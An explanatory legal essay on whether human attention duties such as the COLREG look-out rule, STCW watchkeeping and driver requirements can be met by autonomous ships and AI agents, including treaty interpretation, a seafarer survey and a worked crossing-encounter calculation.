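# Applying legal duties of human attention to autonomous AI agents

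## Laws written for a person who is watching

An attention duty is a legal duty that lawyers have understood to require a person to watch, notice and respond. For example, a ship's crew must keep a look-out, a driver must stay in control of the car, and a manager in a regulated firm must supervise the staff. Legislators wrote most of these duties when only a person could perform them, so they rarely specified that they meant a person. That omission has begun to matter because AI systems now steer vehicles and carry out office work with nobody approving each step. It leaves open whether such a system can comply with an attention duty on its own and, if it cannot, who is in breach.

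The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, but software could steer a cargo ship across a strait at night, using radar and cameras, with nobody on the bridge. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the treaty behind many countries' traffic laws, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and defines a driver as a "person", though a later amendment, article 34 bis, provides for automated driving. A car could now drive itself while its only occupant sleeps in the back. Securities regulators require brokerages to supervise the people who deal for them, but an AI agent could answer clients' messages and place their orders overnight with nobody supervising it.

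Nothing has gone wrong in any of these cases. The ship docks, the car parks itself, and the clients get the shares they asked for. The only possible breach is that a person was absent, and a regulator could object to that without waiting for an accident. But someone suing for negligence normally has to show some damage.

### The four jobs of attention

Paying attention involves four jobs: noticing what is happening, judging what it means, stepping in, and answering for the result. The collision regulations treat these separately, though a good officer may do the first three within a minute without distinguishing them. In the US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, Rule 5, the look-out rule, covers noticing. Rule 7 covers judging, and requires a vessel to determine whether a risk of collision exists, treat any doubt as a risk, and make no assumptions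 from scanty information, especially scanty radar information. Rule 8 covers stepping in. Action to avoid a collision must be positive and taken in ample time, and a vessel that needs longer to assess the situation must slow down or stop. Rule 2 covers answering for the result, and says that nothing in the rules exonerates a vessel, its owner, its master or its crew from the consequences of neglecting them.

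It helps to keep these jobs apart because machines have taken them over at different times and to different extents. Radar has done some of the noticing for decades, and Rule 7 requires a ship with working radar to use it properly. Rule 6, on safe speed, lists radar's weaknesses as things to take into account, including that it may not detect small boats and ice at an adequate range. The drafters seem to have expected an officer to keep watch alongside the radar and to know its weaknesses. People and companies are still liable for the result, and admiralty law has long let claimants proceed against the ship itself.

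At the brokerage, a supervisor who reads the night's orders at eight can notice a bad one and judge it correctly, but by then the agent has already placed it. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only when the responsible party has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. The article is an opinion piece by a lawyer and an AI researcher, without case studies, but the condition is hard to dispute, and it also applies at sea. An officer who wakes to an alarm ninety seconds before a collision is on the bridge and has full authority, but may still be too late to prevent it.

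### The treaties behind a ship's watch

Shipping is a useful case to study because its rules are old, international and unusually detailed about who must watch and from where. Most of them come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The flag State, the country that registers a ship and whose administration certifies it, does most of the policing, and the IMO does none. The master is legally responsible for operating the ship safely. The IMO's 1995 *Amendments to the Annex to the International Convention on Standards of Training* define the master as "the person having command of a ship".

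Four treaties bear on the watch:

- COLREG is the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, and its rules are the collision regulations. According to IMO's *COLREG*, there are 41 of them, and they apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate.
- SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, sets minimum standards for how owners build, equip and operate ships. Governments adopted the first version in 1914, after the Titanic disaster, and the present one in 1974. It also obliges them to see that ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned", in the words of IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.
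- STCW, the convention on standards of training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers, dates from 1978. Until then each government had set its own standards, usually without reference to anyone else's, as IMO's *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW)* recounts. By article III of the *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers, 1978* (1978), it covers seafarers "serving on board" sea-going ships, a phrase that does not obviously reach someone who steers from an office ashore.
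- UNCLOS, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, sets out the general rights and duties of States at sea, including what a flag State must do about the ships on its register.

The IMO's member governments can amend COLREG, SOLAS and STCW, and have often done so. In 2001, for instance, they added a new kind of vessel, the wing-in-ground craft, which flies just above the water, to the collision regulations. UNCLOS is not an IMO treaty, so the IMO's Legal Committee left it out of its review of the law on autonomous ships. According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, such ships will still have to operate within UNCLOS.

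A ship with an empty bridge could satisfy its own flag State and still be detained in a foreign port. A government may inspect a foreign ship in its port if it has clear grounds to believe that the ship falls short of SOLAS. The 1995 text of STCW lists deficiencies that may count as a danger, including the absence from a watch of a person qualified to operate equipment essential to safe navigation. If inspectors decide that this absence endangers people, property or the environment, and nobody corrects it, they may detain the ship.

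### Duties of conduct, of result and of office

Attention duties come in different legal forms, and the cargo ship with the empty bridge fares differently under each.

A duty of conduct prescribes the watching itself. STCW has a plain example in its chapter on watchkeeping. The officer in charge of the navigational watch must be "physically present on the navigating bridge", or in a directly associated place such as the chartroom, at all times while on duty. However well the software steers, an empty bridge does not meet those words. (Lawyers also use "obligation of conduct" more loosely, for any duty to make reasonable efforts. The narrower sense, a duty to do a particular thing in a particular way, is the useful one for watching.)

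A duty of result requires an outcome and leaves the means open. Under Rule 8 of the collision regulations, action to avoid another vessel must "result in passing at a safe distance". If software steers a ship well clear of a ferry, the ship has met that requirement, whether or not a person was on watch.

A duty of office requires that a post exist and that a qualified person hold it. Article 94 of UNCLOS requires the flag State to put every ship on its register "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications (Australian Maritime Safety Authority, *Duties of a flag State to its vessels in Australia*). A ship without a master does not meet this requirement, even if it has never had a collision. But the quoted wording does not say where the master must be, which leaves some room to argue that the master could work ashore.

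Real provisions often mix these forms. After requiring a safe distance, Rule 8 requires careful checks on the manoeuvre until the other vessel is past and clear, which is a duty of conduct. Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* first establishes an office, by requiring every moving vehicle to have a driver, and then regulates conduct, by requiring the driver to keep any activity other than driving to a minimum. It also matters whom a duty binds. The STCW rule about the bridge binds officers, who are people by definition, while Rule 5 binds "every vessel", so a lawyer could more easily argue under Rule 5 that software may keep the look-out.

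STCW requires the navigating officer to be on or beside the bridge, but the same regulation allows the engineer in charge of a watch to be on call, ready to attend the machinery at once and physically present when required. Another chapter provides for the certificates of engineers who serve a "periodically unmanned engine-room". By 1995, then, governments had accepted that an engineer on watch could sometimes be on call instead of present. They still required presence on the bridge, and they continued to write the rules for its watch for human watchkeepers. The same text requires medical standards for eyesight and hearing, and rest periods so that fatigue does not impair the watch.

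### Ships and software that act alone

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can to some degree operate independently of human interaction. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee put such ships on its agenda in 2017, and governments have argued over them ever since. In 2021 the safety and legal committees finished a scoping exercise, in which they went through the IMO's treaties to find the provisions that would prevent autonomous ships from operating, or that would need amendment or clarification to fit them. For that purpose the IMO distinguished four degrees of autonomy:

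| Degree | Who or what runs the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | The crew, with automated processes and decision support; some operations may at times run unsupervised | Yes, ready to take control |
| Two | Operators at another location | Yes, available to take control |
| Three | Operators at another location | None |
| Four | The ship's operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself | Not specified |

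The scale is a better guide to where people are than to how closely they are paying attention. A degree-one ship whose only officer on watch is busy with paperwork may have less human attention paid to the sea than a degree-three ship with an alert operator ashore. Degree four is defined instead by what the operating system can decide, and the definition does not specify whether anyone is aboard.

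The exercise exposed the same difficulty in many treaties. Governments would have to settle what "master", "crew" and "responsible person" mean, particularly at degrees three and four, and whether a remote operator is a seafarer. The Legal Committee added "fault", "negligence" and "intention" to the terms that need thought when autonomous technology causes the harm, but concluded that the treaties in its care could generally accommodate such ships without major adjustment. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, recalls that the industry spent most of the same decade debating whether autonomous ships were commercial progress at all. Few ships sail without a crew, but more of them are now in trials, and in May 2026 the IMO adopted the MASS Code, a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous cargo ships (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*,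 2026).

A ship of degree four is one kind of AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, with little or no human approval of each step. Other agents in late 2026 do office work. An agent sends the letter that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send, and it may then instruct other systems and make a payment. Artzt and deVadoss describe chains of such agents inside firms, where one plans a task, another evaluates the options and a third makes the transaction. They report that in many workflows no human verifies the decisive step.

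At the brokerage, such a chain might start with an agent that misreads a client's instruction to sell. The next agent treats the misreading as fact and picks the best moment for the sale, and a third places the order, perhaps irreversibly, before anyone has looked at the whole sequence. Each agent may have done its step competently, but nothing like a look-out watches over the chain. No flag State certifies the firm's software, and the firm has no equivalent of a ship's master, whom the law already holds responsible for the voyage.

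### Five ways of adapting a duty

Lawmakers, regulators and courts have five main ways to adapt a duty of attention to a system that acts with nobody watching, and they can combine them.

- A court or regulator can give the duty a functional reading, under which any means that achieves its purpose satisfies it.
- An authority can accept a substitute on the ground of equivalence, once someone has shown that it is at least as safe as what the rule prescribes.
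- The operator can move the human to a remote post, such as a remote operations centre on land, and have that person perform the duty from there.
- Lawmakers can give the duty to a company, whether the developer that built the system or the deployer that put it to use.
- Lawmakers can place the duty on the AI agent itself, so that the agent is what must comply.

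## Whether "sight and hearing" in the look-out rule means human senses

Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions, so that it can fully appraise its situation and the risk of collision. Lawyers read this rule in two ways. On the literal reading, sight and hearing are human senses and equipment only adds to them, so a ship with nobody watching breaks the rule however good its cameras are. On the functional reading, the duty falls on the vessel, which can see with a camera and hear with a microphone.

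The choice of reading affects who pays after a collision. A 2024 U.S. Naval Institute article on uncrewed naval craft warns that a vessel without a proper look-out will probably be held at fault unless its owner can prove that the lack of a look-out did not contribute to the collision. If the literal reading is right, the owner of a ship with nobody watching starts every collision case already in breach of the rule, even when a ferry has run into the ship's stern.

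### The rule phrase by phrase

The case for the functional reading begins with the opening words of Rule 5, "every vessel". Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, note that the grammatical subject is the vessel and that the rule does not mention a person's actions. Hirst (2020), a maritime lawyer and master mariner, goes further in *COLREGS*, pointing out that the rule on fog applies to a vessel that "hears" another's signal, so the drafters were willing to attribute a sense to a ship. This argument is weak, because the grammar shows only that Rule 5 does not specify who or what keeps the look-out. In 1972 a ship could hear only through somebody on board. Similarly, a statute under which a company "knows" a fact does not imply that the company could operate without employees.

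"Proper look-out" is harder, because a look-out can be an activity or the person who does it. The Naval Institute's article takes it to mean the person. It draws on a 1922 US Supreme Court decision to describe the traditional look-out as someone specifically designated and trained to spot other vessels and report them to the watch officer. It also cites *The Ariadne* (1872), in which the Supreme Court called the look-out's duty one of the "highest importance", and *Tug Ocean Prince* (1978), in which a federal appeals court held that failing to post a look-out when conditions required one was negligent and a breach of statutory duty. In a 2011 English case about the collision of the *Samco Europe* and the *MSC Prestige*, the judge wrote that safe navigation requires "a good visual lookout" as well as electronic aids. These cases show that courts take the duty seriously. But as the article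 describes them, they concern missing or inadequate look-outs, and in none of them had an owner replaced the look-out with a camera, so the courts did not decide whether something other than a person could do the job.

Rule 5 seems to use "look-out" for an activity rather than a person, since a vessel must maintain it "by" certain means, including sight and hearing. "Proper" sets the standard for that activity. Belgian maritime lawyers took this view when the Comité Maritime International (CMI), a federation of national maritime law associations, asked its members about uncrewed ships. In their reply, published in CMI (2018), they call the look-out "a means to an end" and ask whether newer techniques are at least as good as a human physically on board. They also note that no published Belgian case decides what a proper look-out is. The question was about cameras and microphones used by people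 navigating from the shore, so the lawyers were considering a ship that a person was still watching.

The regulations define neither sight nor hearing. Hirst accepts that everyone has always understood the words as human senses, but thinks they could also cover an electronic eye and ear. Norris (2018), in *Eyes and ears*, explains why the rule puts sight and hearing first. That explanation is a better reason to extend the words, because it also holds for an uncrewed ship. Light and sound supply up-to-date information that does not depend on charts, radar, satellite positioning or AIS, the automatic identification system through which ships broadcast their details by radio. Light also shows much finer detail than radar, because the waves of a common type of marine radar are about 200,000 times longer. It is also extremely difficult to jam or fake the visible scene over a wide area.

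All of these are properties of light and sound, and a camera benefits from them as much as an eye does. On crewed ships, outside microphones already pick up fog signals, and loudspeakers relay them to the bridge. Norris still stops short of the functional reading. Norris thinks Rule 5 may eventually need to refer to "optics and acoustics", but that for now navigators must keep using their eyes and ears.

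The strongest support for the literal reading is the next phrase, "as well as by all available means". A vessel that must keep a look-out by sight and hearing as well as by other means does not comply by using only the other means. The Naval Institute's article cites the American manual *Farwell's Rules of the Nautical Road*, which lists closed-circuit cameras and sound equipment among the aids that supplement a human watchstander without replacing one. *In the Context of Unmanned Vessels*, a master's dissertation (Sun, 2021), tries to bring an "electronic lookout" into the rule as one more available means, but this does not work because sight and hearing would still be missing. A consistent functional reading has to treat cameras and microphones as sight and hearing, and leave radar and AIS among the other means. The dissertation eventually proposes rewording the rule so that sight, hearing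 and an electronic look-out of a set standard would all count as available means.

The rule ends with the purpose of a look-out, "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision". Supporters of the functional reading like this phrase because it names a result, but their opponents reply that machines do not achieve it. Miyoshi and colleagues quote both sides. Zhou and colleagues expected in 2020 that autonomous ships would have safer means of look-out than conventional ones, while Coito wrote in 2021 that sensors had yet to surpass the human eye and ear at a full appraisal. Miyoshi and colleagues suspect that the two sides have different waters in mind. Better equipment could settle the disagreement over whether machines achieve a full appraisal.

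A functional reading of "sight and hearing", under which cameras could count as sight, would not settle whether a human must appraise what they detect. Miyoshi and colleagues observe that a human look-out also filters information unconsciously and makes decisions. Ringbom, whom they quote, would allow extensive automation of the look-out if "the person in charge of the ship" gets an overview at least as good as a human look-out would provide. This reading would let cameras replace the sailor with binoculars, but a ship of degree four, on which software also interprets the images, needs a functional reading of the appraisal as well.

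The Naval Institute's article also argues that an operator ashore cannot keep a look-out "at all times", as the rule requires, because satellite links fail. This is a fair objection to remote watching, but it does not apply to software that runs on the ship.

### Applying the law of treaties

Most writers on the subject accept that equipment could supply the sight and hearing, according to Margat and Stadermann in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*. These writers disagree about whether the existing rule can be interpreted to allow this or whether governments must amend it. Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) set out how to interpret treaties. The Convention does not govern COLREG, because it came into force only in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties. But international courts treat the two articles as customary law,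 so the same method applies.

Article 31 requires an interpreter to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "sight" in 1972 was surely human sight. An interpreter could still read it more broadly by treating it as a generic term, whose meaning the parties expected to change with time. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 2009, when it held that "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua included carrying tourists. Sun makes this argument for "vessel", where it is fairly easy because Rule 3 defines a vessel as "every description of water craft", but "sight" has no such definition. The 2001 amendment also counts somewhat against the argument, because governments added wing-in-ground craft to the rules instead of relying on the breadth of the old words.

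The context gives the literal reading some support. The drafters wrote "radar" where they meant radar, and Rule 8 refers to another vessel "observing visually or by radar", as if these were different things. But that distinction doesn't settle whether a camera, which forms an image from light, counts as sight.

An interpreter must also take account of other rules of international law that apply between the parties. STCW's detailed code, which sets out how to keep a watch, plainly treats the look-out as a person. It allows the officer of the watch to be the sole look-out only in daylight, and only if three conditions hold on each occasion:

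- the officer has assessed the situation carefully and established without doubt that it is safe;
- the assessment takes full account of the weather, visibility, density of traffic, nearby dangers, and the attention that navigating in or near a traffic separation scheme (a system of one-way shipping lanes) demands;
- someone is immediately available to come to the bridge if the situation changes.

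A second person must therefore keep the look-out after dark, whatever radar and cameras the ship carries. Governments that specified how many people must keep watch were not thinking of software. But STCW covers seafarers serving on board, so its code may prescribe only how a crewed ship must carry out Rule 5, not what the rule requires of a ship without a crew.

The strongest argument for the functional reading is COLREG's purpose, which is to prevent collisions. If a system watches at least as well as a person, requiring a person makes nobody safer. But a poor camera would defeat that purpose, so the argument depends on the quality of the system. Classification societies, the private bodies that set technical standards for ships and often inspect them for flag States, have started to specify how good the equipment must be. Margat and Stadermann report that one of them, DNV, expects an autonomous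 ship to recognise the lights, shapes and sound signals in COLREG, and to detect ships and buoys in any direction while it pitches and rolls. Another, Bureau Veritas, expects sensors to detect a life raft or a person in the water several hundred metres away.

Article 31 also gives weight to the parties' later practice if it shows that they agree on the meaning. There is little relevant practice. China seized an uncrewed American craft in 2016 and Iran seized another in 2022, and both countries returned them. The Naval Institute's article presents both seizures as attempts to use the collision regulations against the United States, but the Chinese statement it quotes is about harm to "the safety of navigation and personnel" and does not mention a look-out.

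Article 32 allows an interpreter to consult the treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances in which governments concluded it. The interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning, or to determine one if article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The 1960 regulations dealt with the look-out in Rule 29, and the 1972 text gave it a rule of its own. According to the commentary that Miyoshi and colleagues cite, the change was meant to state the duty positively and emphasise its importance. Ships had crews at the time, and the drafters never considered a look-out kept by artificial intelligence, so they neither approved nor rejected one.

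A functional reading of Rule 5 is defensible on these materials, provided the system is as good as a person. A court could reasonably decide the other way, and since national courts hear most collision cases, courts in Singapore and New York could disagree. Some officials already lean towards the literal reading. The U.S. Coast Guard (2022) published an article by one of its engineers, Lieutenant James Meyers, who writes that on vessels now operating the look-out "must be a person". He asks whether a camera, a microphone or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could replace that person, and concludes that for the time being an autonomous vessel cannot comply with the regulations. The article, which appeared in the Coast Guard's magazine, is his opinion and does not bind a court.

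### When two ships are "in sight of one another"

Human sight also matters in Rule 3(k), where the functional reading is riskier. That rule treats two vessels as being in sight of each other only if one of them "can be observed visually from the other", and this determines which steering rules apply. Rules 11 to 18 apply to vessels in sight of one another. They cover overtaking, meeting head-on and crossing, and they usually require one vessel to give way and the other, the stand-on vessel, to keep its course and speed. Rule 19 applies to vessels that are not in sight of one another in or near an area of restricted visibility, such as fog, and it has no stand-on vessel. Each ship must go at a safe speed, and a ship that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action in ample time if the two are getting dangerously close.

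Suppose the cargo ship with the empty bridge meets a ferry in fog. Their courses cross, and the cargo ship is on the ferry's starboard side. The cargo ship's thermal camera detects the ferry at two miles, while the officer on the ferry sees only fog. If the camera's detection is a visual observation, then one vessel can be observed visually from the other, which seems to be all that Rule 3(k) requires. The crossing rule then applies, so the ferry must keep out of the way of a ship its officer cannot see, and the cargo ship must hold its course and wait. If the detection is not a visual observation, Rule 19 applies, and both ships must act with caution.

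Miyoshi and colleagues argue for the second result, which is obviously safer. They compare the case to the familiar one of a ship with radar meeting a ship without it in fog. The crossing rules do not apply there just because one ship has detected the other, and they see no reason to treat a better sensor differently. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar result by requiring each vessel to see the other, so that in fog only two autonomous ships could be in sight of one another. This reading fits the words "one another" better than it fits "one can be observed visually from the other". Movaghar's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Application of International Laws on Navigation and Collision* (2023), lists the phrase as a potential gap in the regulations.

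The problem arises only when a camera shows something that an eye could not see. The test in Rule 3(k) is whether a vessel "can be observed", so it does not matter whether anyone is looking. On a clear day the ferry's officer could see the cargo ship, so the two are in sight of one another whether or not observation by camera counts. Small craft are a harder case. CHIRP's *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels* describes a large ship in the North Atlantic meeting two small uncrewed vessels. The ship's AIS and radar detected both from seven nautical miles away, but they were difficult to see even in a mild sea. The crew of such a ship may know for some time that a vessel is there before the two are in sight of one another and the crossing rules begin to apply.

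Strictly requiring a human observer would lead to an absurd result. Suppose two ships with nobody on board meet at noon in perfect visibility. If only a person on one of them can observe visually, the ships are never in sight of one another, so Rules 11 to 18 do not apply. Rule 19 does not apply either, because there is no fog. That leaves the general rules on look-out, speed and avoiding collision, which do not settle which ship gives way. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows interpreters to use supplementary means of interpretation when the ordinary reading of a treaty leads to a manifestly absurd result.

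One sensible test is whether a person of normal eyesight, standing on the ship, could have seen the other vessel. This keeps the human eye as the measure without requiring a human. Hirst suggests something similar, that because the powers of the eye are well documented, programmers should be able to teach an autonomous ship to recognise when visibility is poor enough for Rule 19 to apply. An officer can decide this as the mist comes down, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* notes that developers must either program such decisions in advance, in a predictable way, or rely on machine learning.

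American authorities also distinguish visual observation from radar. Alan Weigel's article *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (Marine Link, 2022) quotes the explanation that accompanied Congress's enactment of the *Inland Navigational Rules Act of 1980* (1980), which unified the rules for inland waters. According to that explanation, electronic observations, "such as those obtained from radar", are not meant as "a substitute for visual observations". Weigel adds that US courts have held that only observations with the human eye, not radar, meet the in-sight requirement.

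This is less decisive than it sounds, because the article names none of the decisions and the point it attributes to them is about radar. A judge who contrasts radar with "the human eye" has ruled on radar, and may have used that phrase only because it was a natural way to put the contrast. "Electronic observations" is broader than radar and could well include a camera, but the term comes from the background to a domestic statute, which may persuade a foreign court but cannot bind it. Weigel treats the matter as open, and asks whether detection by an infrared camera is "visual" and how much of a vessel the camera must detect before the vessel is in sight.

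It may be best to read the two rules differently, so that a camera can satisfy "sight" in Rule 5 but cannot make a vessel visible under Rule 3(k) when no eye could see it. Lawyers dislike giving related words in one treaty different meanings, but these rules have different purposes. Rule 5 is about gathering information, and more of it helps any look-out. Philip Roche, a partner at Norton Rose Fulbright, suggests that thermal cameras might have picked up the *Alexandra I* much earlier than the master of the *Ever Smart*, who made her out only once her deck lights were on. Rule 3(k) determines which set of manoeuvres applies to a pair of ships, and it fails if one of them cannot tell which set that is. Hirst would add a single definition to Rule 3 that extends "by sight", "visually", "by hearing" and "hears" to electronic equipment, and so has to take care over which equipment qualifies. Radar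 could not, Hirst says, and thermal cameras raise a similar difficulty in fog.

### What seafarers expect

Between November 2020 and February 2021, Miyoshi and colleagues at Kobe University surveyed 130 pilots, captains and officers, the kind of people who would meet these ships at sea. Most came from two shipping companies, 20 belonged to a pilots' association and six worked for a training agency. About two-thirds had at least eight years' experience at sea.

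One question asked whether an autonomous ship's look-out should resemble human senses or should evaluate the risk of collision only from numerical data. Of the 130 respondents, 102 (78.5%) wanted both, 14 chose something similar to human senses, and 14 chose data alone. So nearly nine in ten wanted something like sight and hearing to remain part of the look-out. This doesn't show that they supported the literal reading, because the question asked how the look-out should work, not whether a person had to be watching.

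The respondents were more concerned with knowing whether another vessel was autonomous. When asked how autonomous ships should change the use of Rule 5, 98 said they would first find this out and then navigate accordingly. Almost all, 125, wanted autonomous ships to broadcast a signal through AIS or similar means, and 89 wanted them to show special lights or shapes.

On restricted visibility, 85 respondents (65.4%) saw no need to revise the rules and 45 (34.6%) wanted them revised. Contrary to these figures, the paper's discussion says that a majority wanted revision. In the breakdown by employer and nationality, 29 of the 40 non-Japanese seafarers favoured revision, compared with 17 of the 90 Japanese respondents. These add up to 46, one more than the overall figure of 45. A sample with more non-Japanese seafarers might have produced the opposite majority, so the survey is poor evidence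 of what seafarers in general think about Rule 19.

### The navigation chapter of the MASS Code

The MASS Code gave governments a chance to settle the meaning of the look-out. Its chapter 16, on safety of navigation, appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The chapter divides navigation into four functions: planning the voyage, situational awareness, avoiding collision and grounding, and following and monitoring the route. Any or all of them may be autonomous or remotely operated.

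For the second function, the navigation system should, under the Code, maintain "adequate situational awareness for the purpose of ensuring safe navigation". It should continuously monitor all the information necessary for safe navigation, based on the ship's operational envelope, which is the conditions and limits within which the ship is approved to operate. It should also continuously analyse the situation and predict how it will develop, and make its information and analysis accessible as necessary. These provisions don't mention eyes, ears or a person who keeps a look-out. They read much like Rule 5 without the reference to sight and hearing, and they cover appraising the situation as well as observing it.

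But the same chapter states that an autonomous ship should comply with COLREG and have a means of acting in accordance with it to prevent collisions. Chapter 16 does not define "look-out", "sight" or "visually", and it does not provide that adequate situational awareness amounts to a proper look-out. A lawyer who favours the functional reading can argue that the IMO would hardly allow software to take over situational awareness if Rule 5 required human sight, but an opponent who favours the literal reading can answer that the Code is not mandatory, that it does not change the treaty's words, and that a ship must meet both requirements. The Code could have counted as an agreement on how to interpret Rule 5 if governments had written one into it. As it stands, a flag State could certify a ship under the Code, and a court elsewhere could still find after a collision that the ship had no look-out.

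## Rules that call for a seafarer's judgement

Even if a court accepts that cameras can keep a look-out, the cargo ship with the empty bridge must still act on what they detect. The collision regulations often set the standard for this by what a competent seafarer would do. Rule 2(a) holds ships and those who run them responsible for neglecting the rules and also for neglecting "any precaution which may be required by the ordinary practice of seamen" (IMO's 2026 edition), so a ship can be at fault even if it obeys every specific rule.

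Rule 2(b) deals with the opposite case, in which obeying a rule would cause a collision. Anyone applying the rules must have due regard to special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules "to avoid immediate danger". The rule requires such a departure as well as permitting it, so an officer who steers into another ship cannot plead that a rule prescribed the course. The danger must be immediate and the departure necessary, so an officer cannot invoke Rule 2(b) to save time.

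Rule 8 applies the same standard to a ship taking action to avoid a collision, which must have due regard to "good seamanship". The ship must turn or change speed by enough to be noticeable from the other ship, and avoid a series of small alterations.

The regulations do not define good seamanship, and Margat and Stadermann find no definition that everyone accepts. They quote Trowers, who sets the standard at the average good master and crew, without extraordinary ability or unusual caution. They also describe a survey by Aalberg and Bye that asked seafarers what the term meant. The seafarers put safety on board first, and also considered cooperation among the crew and professional skill important. Younger seafarers, and those more comfortable with complex modern equipment, attached less importance to good seamanship, which suggests that the standard changes as ships change.

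This makes the standard harder to automate than detection. An engineer can test a camera by putting a buoy at a known distance, because the buoy's presence doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A precaution is required if competent people would have taken it. A court decides that after the collision, often with advice from experienced mariners, but developers have to decide it in advance.

In 2020, according to Margat and Stadermann, Zhou and colleagues called good seamanship the "spiritual core" of the regulations, but noted that designers of collision-avoidance software tended to leave it out and encode selected rules. In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues (2025) similarly found that almost all the products and prototypes they reviewed encoded only Rule 8 and Rules 13 to 17, because those rules translate easily into geometry.

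### A crossing encounter in figures

Suppose the cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots in clear weather. A bulk carrier is four nautical miles away, bearing 045° (north-east), and heading west, also at 12 knots. Officers assess such a meeting by two numbers, the time until the ships are closest and the distance between them at that moment. Trainees practise reporting both in the simulator that *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes. If both ships hold their course and speed, the time is

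$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}$$

where **r** is the bulk carrier's position relative to the cargo ship and **v** is its velocity relative to the cargo ship. Writing the eastward part first and the northward part second, **r** is (2.83, 2.83) nautical miles, and **v** is (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12) knots. The product **r**·**v** is −67.9 and |**v**|² is 288, so *t* is 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes. In that time the bulk carrier moves (−2.83, −2.83) miles relative to the cargo ship. That reduces the distance between them to zero, so they collide.

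An officer with a compass could reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic, because the bulk carrier stays on a bearing of 045° as it gets closer. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision is deemed to exist when the bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change.

Rule 15, as reprinted in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 4, Navigation Rules* (2022), requires the vessel that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. The bulk carrier is on the cargo ship's starboard bow, so the cargo ship must give way. If it turns 30° to starboard at once, it crosses behind the bulk carrier and the two ships come no closer than about one mile, ignoring the time the turn takes. If it waits seven minutes, the same turn leaves only half a mile. Software can do all of this easily. But Rule 8 requires a "safe distance" without giving a figure,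 and half a mile might be more than enough off a harbour entrance but alarmingly close in the open sea.

The officer on the bulk carrier, the stand-on vessel, has the harder decision. Rule 17 requires this ship to keep its course and speed at first. It *may* manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the cargo ship is not taking appropriate action, and it *must* do so once the cargo ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. If it manoeuvres before it has to, it should avoid turning to port, because the cargo ship could still make a late turn to starboard and hit it. When the ships are one mile apart, about three and a half minutes remain. The cargo ship's inaction becomes "apparent" at some point before then, but exactly when depends on what the officer supposes is happening on the other bridge, and experience of other officers is a poor guide to that if the bridge is empty.

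A tanker is now also heading north at 15 knots, half a mile east of the cargo ship and four-tenths of a mile behind it. Because the tanker is overtaking, it must keep clear of the cargo ship, and the cargo ship must keep its course and speed. But the cargo ship must also give way to the bulk carrier. The 30° turn that was right without the tanker now takes the cargo ship across the tanker's path, and unless the tanker reacts, they collide or almost collide in about five minutes. If the cargo ship holds its course, it meets the bulk carrier in 14 minutes.

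A good officer would probably slow down. If the cargo ship slowed to six knots, the bulk carrier would pass more than a mile away, although a heavy ship needs some minutes to lose that much speed. Slowing breaks the duty to keep a steady speed for the tanker, but it doesn't harm the tanker, which is off to one side and would get past sooner. The officer might also notice that the tanker has the bulk carrier on its own starboard bow and so will probably turn to starboard, which would make room. The rules contain none of this reasoning. Rule 8 requires a ship to slacken speed if necessary to avoid a collision, but the regulations don't rank that requirement against Rule 17. With 14 minutes left, the danger is probably not "immediate" enough for Rule 2(b) either.

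### Tests of automated compliance

Before researchers can test whether software follows the rules, they have to replace the rules' imprecise terms with numbers. *Staying on Spec* (2026) describes a compliance-monitoring program that treats an encounter as head-on if the other vessel approaches from within 10° of the bow. Rule 14 refers only to vessels on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses", and requires an officer in doubt to assume that the situation is head-on. An officer might well be in doubt at 11° and would then have to make that assumption, but the program would not classify the encounter as head-on.

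*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses cut-offs to decide when to act. It considers another ship only if the time to closest approach and the distance at that point are both below set limits. It then rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision, allowing for errors in the other ship's measured position and speed, and picks the remaining velocity closest to the ship's intended one. Another constraint makes the ship pass on the side the rules require. If no velocity satisfies all the constraints, the program orders the ship to stop. That is often sensible, and Rule 8 provides for it, but stopping could cause a collision if another ship is following close behind.

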